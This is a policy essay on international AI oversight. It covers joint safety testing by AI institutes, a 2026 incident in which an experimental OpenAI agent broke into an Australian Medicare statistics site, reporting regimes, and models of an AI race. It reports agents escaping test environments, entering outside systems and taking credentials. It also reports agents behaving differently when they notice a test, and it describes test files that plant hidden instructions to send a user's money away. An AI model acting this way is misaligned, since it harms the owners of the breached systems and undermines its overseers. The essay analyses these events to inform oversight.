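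A third language model also graded the responses. Human reviewers disagreed with its grades in 18.9% of the Japanese cases and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often because an opening warning led the model to accept a response that went on to give harmful information. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt meant to test for copyright violations was harmless under their country's law, because the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there.

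For the hacking tasks, the institutes agreed on their prompts in advance and spent less time reconciling results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking the results as a sign that any model is safe or fit for release.

### Testing agents

Nine members took part in the agent test. The United States did not, although the testers used an American government version of one hacking benchmark. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, which agents carried out with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger.

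The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures overstate the danger of the agents, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in execution failures. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One agreed to invent a false identity for a social security application, then advised the user to use such simulations "responsibly and ethically". It might have behaved differently if it had thought the application was real.

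In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the instructions nor doubling the amount of text an agent could process made a significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened the results of the model labelled E but not those of the model labelled F. UK AISI's summary of the test, *International joint testing exercise*, mistakenly swaps the two models.

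Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its real name was encrypt.py, and this mistake alone caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. For Model F, a keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of failed attempts. Such errors matter for safety because they make a model look less capable of hacking than it is.

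The members of the network, now called NAAIMES, drew on this work for their first guidance document, published in July 2026. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) tells evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start and to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them adapt the prompts if they want to find the best a model can do. Following this advice would have left the gap in the reading test, but a regulator would have known which score to use.

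The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agents, deliberate attempts to break safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave and the interpretation of results. A government worried about another break-in like those of summer 2026 would need help with most of these. The members plan to cover agents next. They had published no further joint test by October 2026, so their newest shared measurements are of models from 2025 or earlier.

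### Who runs the models

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published record of each member's part in the three tests. The leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the AI Office ran some tests of their own. There is no published record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the tests.

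Kenyan staff wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test does not give an institute authority over it, but acknowledge that the documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Either way, an institute that depends on another country's computers cannot easily repeat a result it doubts, so its government has to trust that result.

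### Permission to look

Anyone can download and test an open model, but an institute generally needs the developer's agreement to examine a closed one before release. The American and British institutes jointly tested two closed models before release in late 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes their work on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then tested OpenAI's o1 during a limited period of access and gave the company their findings before it released the model, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. The two governments arranged each test with the developer, outside the network. Canada's institute has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere, as the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records.

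A developer can also decline to submit a model, or submit it late. The British institute received Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. In the week after the network's launch, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) described Britain as leaning away from a law requiring developers to submit their models.

The European Commission is different, because since August 2026 its AI Office has had the legal power to examine models sold in the EU. But Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information. The Commission may share such information with regulators outside the EU only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it, and whether an institute that is not a regulator would qualify is unclear.

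### What one institute may tell another

Under the founding statement, members may share the results of their own national tests "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each institute. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. She focused on those two because they have frontier developers in their countries and therefore the most information to share.

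A year later the members had not settled what to share, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists among the unresolved problems. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute has since proposed that published reports give readers enough detail to understand and trust a result, but leave out test questions about weapons or hacking and methods for getting past safeguards, because criminals could use them. That is sensible for a public report, but another government would need this material to check an alarming result. Institutes may pass it on in private. Australia and Canada, for instance, have signed a memorandum on exchanging information about risks, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Government.

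The network has published no rule requiring members to warn each other. Suppose country A's institute had found, before release, that the agent in the hospital example could reach outside networks. Country B's institute would have heard about it only if A's institute chose to share the finding and had not promised the developer to keep it confidential.

### Should the network have authority?

Judged against the four conditions, the network has a goal, but it is to improve measurement, not to limit risk. It cannot act on a developer. It can publish its own joint tests, but it cannot release a member's confidential findings, require a company to submit a model or delay a launch. Its members know a great deal about how tests go wrong but, as a group, much less about the newest models. They can observe open models freely, but closed ones mostly by permission. Their work to make measurements consistent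 is useful, but nobody has connected the results to a means of limiting risk.

Many of the members' advantages come from their lack of power. A company is more willing to share an unreleased model with testers who cannot fine it. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, can belong to a technical forum without contradicting itself. In February 2026 its standards agency, NIST, announced the members' agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Technical staff can also move quickly. The three institutes in the pilot needed about two months and a weekly meeting, while a treaty would have taken years.

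Another reason for caution is that, according to the British institute, evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). A company would have good grounds to sue if its launch depended on a score that shifts by nine points when the instructions change.

Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless want a network of institutes to have authority to pause development. The best argument for some authority is that testers otherwise need a developer's permission, and a developer has the strongest reason to refuse when it is rushing to release a model or worried about what they will find. Members can also drop out, as the United States did for the agent test. The governments and companies that signed the November 2026 declaration on AI safety and security in Paris did not change this. They recognised in the text, which the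 Government of the Netherlands published as the Paris Declaration, that the network could make results more comparable, but they gave it no right to obtain any.

The tests' unreliability is a good reason not to let the network stop a launch, but a much weaker reason to let companies keep testers out, since testers need access to the newest models to improve their methods. At present, requiring developers to let their national institute test their models, and institutes to share serious findings with one another, would therefore do more good than giving the network the power to halt releases. National legislatures could impose most of these requirements without a new international body.

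Companies might become more guarded if what they showed one institute could reach a regulator elsewhere. The AI Office's continued membership in the network should provide some evidence on this, because the Office can now fine developers. If companies keep giving the other members access to unreleased models, the fear that regulatory authority would destroy trust is probably exaggerated.

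## Who is told when an AI system causes harm abroad

In the hospital example, the victim noticed first, and the difficulty was reaching someone in country A who could stop the agent. In a real case in 2026, by contrast, an American company's agent broke into an Australian government website. The Australians apparently didn't notice, and they found out only because the company eventually told them.

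### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of its tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a site where Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, publishes statistics. OpenAI said the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient's records (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

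Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the Medicare site | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old test and training runs | OpenAI |
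| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | Services Australia's security team |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | The government's cyber security specialists |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator | The centre of government |
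| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | The same |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach at the UN General Assembly | The public |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays The Guardian's reporting, gives the dates of the call to the Signals Directorate and the first request for details. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) gives the date of the prime minister's speech.

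News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the break-in. It then investigated for 29 days before writing to anyone in Australia, and the Australian government took another nine days to pass the message from an inbox to the prime minister's office.

Most proposals for faster reporting deal with the middle period, between discovery and report. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 24 hours of discovery, Services Australia could have fixed its site in mid-August, about four weeks earlier. But that deadline would not have shortened the longest delay, which came before OpenAI discovered the breach. According to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its records after the break-in at Hugging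 Face, which it reported on 21 July. A duty to monitor agents while they run would have saved more time than a duty to report.

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff saw models escaping their test environment in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare breach, and let the evaluation continue. The account comes from OpenAI's own technical report on the Hugging Face case. Nobody had been hurt, so few reporting schemes would have covered the incident, although a near miss is often the least harmful way for a regulator to learn about a risk.

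OpenAI's first message was also partly wrong. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's statement later that month said the model had retrieved some. Early reports often contain such mistakes, and OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to be complete. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the break-in and its response.

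OpenAI had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, before the breach became public, and that Marles said Altman did not mention it. Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the international network of institutes, but it heard about the breach from its own government, nine days after the email.

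### Which laws required a warning

Probably none did. Australia has several laws on reporting security incidents, but they put the duty on the victim. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. These rules were designed for criminal intruders, who can't be expected to report themselves, and they don't help if the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion.

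Before the breach, the government had been considering a wider disclosure duty. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a plan to let Services Australia force other organisations to disclose breaches quickly if they involve government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. The plan was also aimed at organisations that had lost data, not at one whose software had taken it.

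In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another kind is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The theft of some health statistics does not fit these descriptions well. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's emergency services office, not the Australian government. No federal law appears to have required a report to a foreign government.

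It is unclear whether the break-in itself was illegal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, and that several Australian experts have called for a prosecution. Much of the criminal law on hacking depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

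### What Australia did next

The Australian government first told departments, in late September, to review the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported. It also asked its own agencies to conduct an inquiry.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It was also critical of the government. Australia had designed and tested its procedures for malicious hackers, and officials were unsure whether an accidental intrusion by an AI agent was something new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. In Leveson's terms, the government's process model did not include this kind of event, so the disclosure moved slowly through the government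 even after it arrived.

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that neglect mandatory security measures, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber security incidents. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. A duty that broad would probably have covered the escapes in May. The review also suggests making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

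None of this is law yet. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new laws will start in 2027. The review asks the government only to "consider" compulsory reporting with a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date.

The planned standards would bind companies that want to operate in Australia, so their force comes from access to the Australian market. That should work on OpenAI, which apologised publicly and, according to Xinhua, agreed to send a senior executive to a parliamentary inquiry. It would work less well for a small country, or on a developer with no business in Australia. This limit may be why the review recommends encouraging frontier companies to carry out research and safety work in Australia "to maximise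 leverage".

The reports would also go only to the Australian government. If the same agent had entered systems in New Zealand, New Zealand would need its own reporting law, or Australia's willingness to share the information, to find out. A company whose agent had reached twenty countries might have to report to twenty regulators, each with its own form, deadline and definition of an incident.

### Other break-ins during tests

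The Medicare case was one of several. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September 2026 in which its models entered real outside systems during cyber security tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

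Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies whose models caused them. A victim that had not detected the intrusion depended on the developer to find it in its logs, work out whose system it was and get in touch. Responsible companies may well do this, and Anthropic published its own analysis of what its models had done wrong. But the developer decides how thoroughly to look, and each discovery is embarrassing and possibly expensive. Counts of disclosed incidents are therefore a poor guide to which company's models cause the most trouble. A company that reviews billions of old runs, as OpenAI did, will find more incidents than a company that reviews none.

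### The existing channels

Several schemes for reporting AI incidents already exist.

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does anything cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor and reporting framework | Harm from AI, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | None | A public database | Anyone can read it, but nobody has to report |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within the EU |
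| EU Code of Practice | The same, sorted by type of harm | 2 to 15 days | The same | Within the EU |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State emergency services office, or another suitable authority if the danger is imminent | No duty to tell other countries |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | A state office | No duty to tell other countries |
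| Paris Call (the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security) | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and warning signs of serious harm | None | Nobody named | That is the aim, but nobody has to report |

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has the widest view of AI incidents. Its monitor gathers them from news reports around the world, so it can't include an incident before journalists report it. It could not have included the Medicare breach until Albanese announced it. The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, which lists 29 items a report could contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it. If countries adopted the framework, a company could send the same form to many regulators.

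The EU's Code of Practice has the most precise deadlines. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August. But the model was for internal use and the victim was outside the EU, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the breach. Even if it had, the AI Office would have had no clear duty to warn Australia.

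The Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, comes closest to what Australia needed because it covers information passed between companies and governments as well as between governments. But the commitment is loosely worded. The Dutch list of signatories also includes OpenAI but neither Australia nor the United States, so if the case happened again, OpenAI would be the only one of the three to have made the commitment. The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but only between themselves.

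No rule requires that a country's government be told when an AI system causes harm there. Under the laws that set reporting deadlines, reports go to the regulator in the jurisdiction that passed the law. The cross-border reporting schemes set no deadlines.

### How states report disease outbreaks

Governments faced a similar problem with epidemics. In 2003, the International Health Regulations required them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to the World Health Organization (WHO). SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and China's government made its first official report to the WHO in February 2003. The disease spread to more than two dozen countries and territories and killed almost 800 people.

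States agreed on a revision in 2005 that replaced the short list with a test. They must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For any other event, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

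If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and 24 hours after the assessment to send the notification. The questions can cover a disease nobody has seen before. A similar test would be useful for AI because the next incident may look nothing like the last. The Medicare breach would have required notification under such a test, even though the damage was small, because it was unexpected and had already crossed a border.

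Each state must also keep an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. A similar rule for AI incidents would have kept OpenAI's email from sitting unread overnight in an inbox for public tips.

The WHO may use unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors, without waiting for the government concerned to report a danger. It must then ask that government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may tell other states what it knows. States must also report, as far as they can, evidence of a danger outside their own territory. Because the news may get out anyway, a government gains less by staying silent.

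States have often failed to comply. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a public notice by the city's health authority and from an online alert service. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020, and China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Many governments have also lacked the means to detect outbreaks, and so to report them. Most missed the original 2012 deadline for building the laboratories and surveillance that the regulations require.

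Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, against the WHO's advice. The International Health Regulations don't penalize countries for hiding outbreaks or compensate them for reporting them. An AI company that discloses an accident faces lawsuits and bad publicity. An AI reporting scheme would therefore have the same weakness unless it gave some protection to companies that report honestly or fined those that stay silent.

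The regulations still made a difference, because they gave the WHO the right to ask and set a deadline for the answer. No international body had the right to ask OpenAI or the US government about the Medicare site. Reporting also starts differently. Doctors and hospitals report disease to a health ministry, which then reports to the WHO. For AI, the first report has to come from a company, and a government can't pass on what its own companies don't have to tell it. An international duty to report would therefore need national laws requiring companies to report to their governments, and would have to cover harm that starts in a country as well as harm that occurs there.

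### Could outsiders detect incidents themselves?

The WHO's use of unofficial reports has a possible counterpart in AI. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international service, independent of AI developers, to monitor for AI systems operating outside human control. Based on 14 interviews with specialists and a review of earlier research, it identifies 12 kinds of trace that such systems might leave, including conversations that users post online, unexpected network connections, and differences between what an agent tells its operator and what it does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain has already collected hundreds of incidents from published conversations.

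Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the best clues are in company logs. They rate detecting unexpected connections as hardly feasible from outside but highly feasible for someone with a regulator's access to data. Their paper, dated 23 June 2026, five days after the Medicare breach, describes its methods as untested because nobody had yet confirmed a real case of loss of control. The breach may not have met the definition of loss of control either, but it shows how little outsiders can sometimes see, because OpenAI's model had no public users to post its conversations. Monitoring from open sources should work better for widely used products than for experiments inside a company, like those that caused the break-ins of 2026.

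### Why capabilities are harder to report

Governments also need to know what the newest models can do before anything goes wrong. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Any regulator that was barely keeping up before will now fall behind. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

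That reason is serious. If an accident report shows that an agent escaped because of a badly configured network, competitors will check their own networks, and everyone is safer. But if a report explains how a company doubled its rate of progress, competitors will try to do the same, so the evidence that would convince a sceptical government may also show competitors how to speed up.

AI capabilities also improve without a victim, a specific date or a broken system to prompt a report. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much improvement is worth reporting, and the Seoul ministers could not agree on such thresholds. There is also no one like the doctor in Wuhan to raise the alarm independently, because only employees and invited evaluators can see what an unreleased model does.

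Both kinds of information can need to be kept secret. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a weakness that other hackers could have used, so the email had to stay confidential until the agency had fixed the problem. That information lost most of its value after the repair, while a better way to train models may stay valuable for years.

The health regulations ran into the same difficulty with virus samples. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Indonesia could report its cases without giving up anything valuable, but the samples were worth money. It took states until 2011 to agree on a framework that linked sharing such viruses to a share of the benefits.

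One way around the problem is to share the conclusion and keep the evidence secret, as METR did when it published its estimate without the redacted material. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an evaluator who has seen the evidence can correct a company even when it can't share that evidence. Some information already reaches regulators in confidence. California, for example, requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

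This works only for people who trust the evaluator. An American official may accept METR's word, but a Chinese official has little reason to rely on an American non-profit whose report an American company has redacted. A report from a Chinese equivalent would be just as unlikely to persuade American officials. An evaluator that both accepted would help, but sharing even a conclusion without the details behind it can be dangerous. If a government learns that a foreign company's models are improving twice as fast, it may decide that it needs stricter safety rules, or that its own companies need to hurry.

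## Governments that want both safety and advantage

How a government responds to a rival's progress depends on what it wants. A legislature usually sets a regulator's goal, and the board and the law set the goal of a company's safety managers, but no higher body sets a government's goal. The large powers want AI systems that stay under control, but they also want the economic growth and military strength that the most capable systems could bring.

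Having two goals isn't a fault in itself, but they can conflict. A householder could set a thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees and the heating bill under £100 a month. It can do both in mild weather but not in a cold January. Unless the householder has decided which goal comes first, the outcome then depends on how somebody happened to wire the thermostat.

Airlines also have two goals, safety and profit. If one airline saves money on maintenance, its competitors feel pressure to do the same, but the regulator holds them all to a common minimum, so a careful airline doesn't lose business by meeting it. Without such a minimum, standards tend to slip. Leveson, drawing on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes how organisations under competitive pressure drift towards accidents through many small decisions to save time or money, each of which looks reasonable to the person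 making it.

Governments can relax limits in the same way. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the US government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Days later he told agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI development, in one of several orders listed in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). The order's stated aim was American dominance in AI, but competition with China was not the only reason for the change, since the two presidents disagree about regulation in general. Other governments could object but could not restore the duty to report.

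### Two states choose a speed

Suppose two states, X and Y, both host frontier developers, and each must decide whether to slow development or race. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a state, counting safety, wealth and power together.

| | Y slows | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| X slows | X gets 3, Y gets 3 | X gets 0, Y gets 4 |
| X races | X gets 4, Y gets 0 | X gets 1, Y gets 1 |

If Y slows, X gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If Y races, X gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better for X whatever Y does, so it is X's dominant strategy. Y faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed. Promises don't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each state gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that the other will keep its own.

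Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the racer's own systems might escape its control. X then does best by matching Y. If Y slows, slowing gives X 3 instead of 2, and if Y races, racing is still better. If X thinks Y will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so slowing is better when q is above one half. Two governments that would both like to slow down may therefore race because each doubts the other. Talks and inspections can help even if nobody can punish a cheat, because they only have to raise q above one half.

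If racing alone is still worth the original 4 points, a state needs another reason to hold back. Suppose inspectors catch a racing state with probability p, and it then loses F points. Racing alone is now worth 4 − pF on average, against 3 for slowing. Racing when the other state races is worth 1 − pF, against 0 for slowing. In both cases slowing is better once pF exceeds 1. If inspectors catch half of all racing states, the penalty has to be more than 2 points. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 10, far more than a state could gain by racing. Better inspection can thus make up for a mild penalty, which is useful because few countries could impose a harsh one on the United States or China.

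The calculation assumes that somebody penalises a racing state even when its rival is racing too. If only the rival can impose the penalty, it may not want to while it is racing itself. A large enough penalty would still remove the temptation to race alone, but if both states were already racing, neither would want to stop first, which is again a problem of trust. A third party that penalised both states would avoid this problem.

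States also make this choice repeatedly, so each can punish the other later for racing. Suppose each slows until the other races, and then races for good. With the numbers in the table, slowing is in a state's interest if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Trade agreements rely partly on this kind of threat. The threat is less reliable for frontier AI, because one state might gain a lead that the other could never close, and because a state can't respond until it notices that its rival has sped up.

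### Is racing inevitable?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, several competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a competitor down and so lowers its score, and the highest score wins. Each competitor therefore has a reason to cut safety, and any cut pushes the others to cut theirs. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

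The risk depends on how much the competitors mind losing, which the model represents by a number e. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If everyone can see everyone's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a winner with a lead of 0.2 has a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. When e is 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster.

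Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as competitors learn more about one another's capabilities. Openness could therefore make a race worse, but the effect may depend on what competitors share. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that immediately publish all their research findings. No company can then get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together, though Gan points out that real publication comes late and is never complete. A company that learns only that a rival is ahead has a reason to hurry, but if it also learns the rival's methods, it can catch up. Governments that exchange conclusions about each other's models but keep the methods secret could therefore increase the danger.

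*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which competitors race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. Each competitor compares being first with being second. A catastrophe would hit both competitors whoever is first, so it cancels out of the comparison.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a different result with two firms that can change speed or stop at any time. The danger depends on how far their capabilities have gone beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing can be stable, but so can pacing, in which the firms wait for safety research to catch up. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour pacing. But racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

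These two models differ mainly in whether a competitor can expect its rival to hold back. In the example of X and Y, suppose both states lose D points whenever either races. If Y is going to race anyway, X loses D whatever it does, and still gains a point by racing. If Y is willing to slow, X gets 3 points by slowing and 4 − D by racing, so slowing is better once D exceeds 1. A large shared danger therefore turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, but a state that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing.

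In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain these choices. Volunteers are not governments, but their behaviour looks more like the trust problem than the dilemma, in which the best move is the same whatever the opponent does. It also suggests that a state that thinks it is losing will be harder to persuade.

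### The White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that two days later, before meeting President Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. That week his Treasury secretary had proposed that the two countries notify each other of certain AI incidents, so the administration was more willing to cooperate in private than it sounded in public.

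On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't enter outside systems in unintended ways.
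2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

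If the companies carry it out, the accord could make them safer. An outside auditor might have asked OpenAI why it continued an evaluation after staff saw models escaping. But the auditor's findings go to the board, which decides what to do about them. The government has no part in any of the four layers.

The accord also sets no limit on speed, and Gan's calculations suggest how much that omission could matter. In his main scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If every company must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but is still free to race, the chance falls only to 53.6%. The 75% is an assumption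 borrowed from another group's scenario, not a forecast, and the other figures depend heavily on it. The comparison is still informative, because safety spending in this model does not reduce what a company gains by arriving first.

The US government has kept control over its developers. It ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, and it asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6. It seems to want to decide each case as it arises rather than adopt a rule that would bind it or its companies in advance. That freedom is valuable to Washington, but a foreign government trying to estimate q can't learn much from case-by-case decisions.

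### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, four days before Amodei signed the accord at the White House, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

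The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A safety engineer would usually count a developer's ability to restrain its model as a safeguard, but a general might worry that the company could restrain it during an operation. Both are right given their goals. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, since Americans elect officials, not Anthropic's executives, to decide how to defend the country.

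National courts can correct a government to some extent. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But the judges were applying American law to a dispute between an American company and its own government. They had no authority to decide whether other countries would be safer if the US military accepted Anthropic's limits, and no other institution has that authority either.

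### China's stated aims

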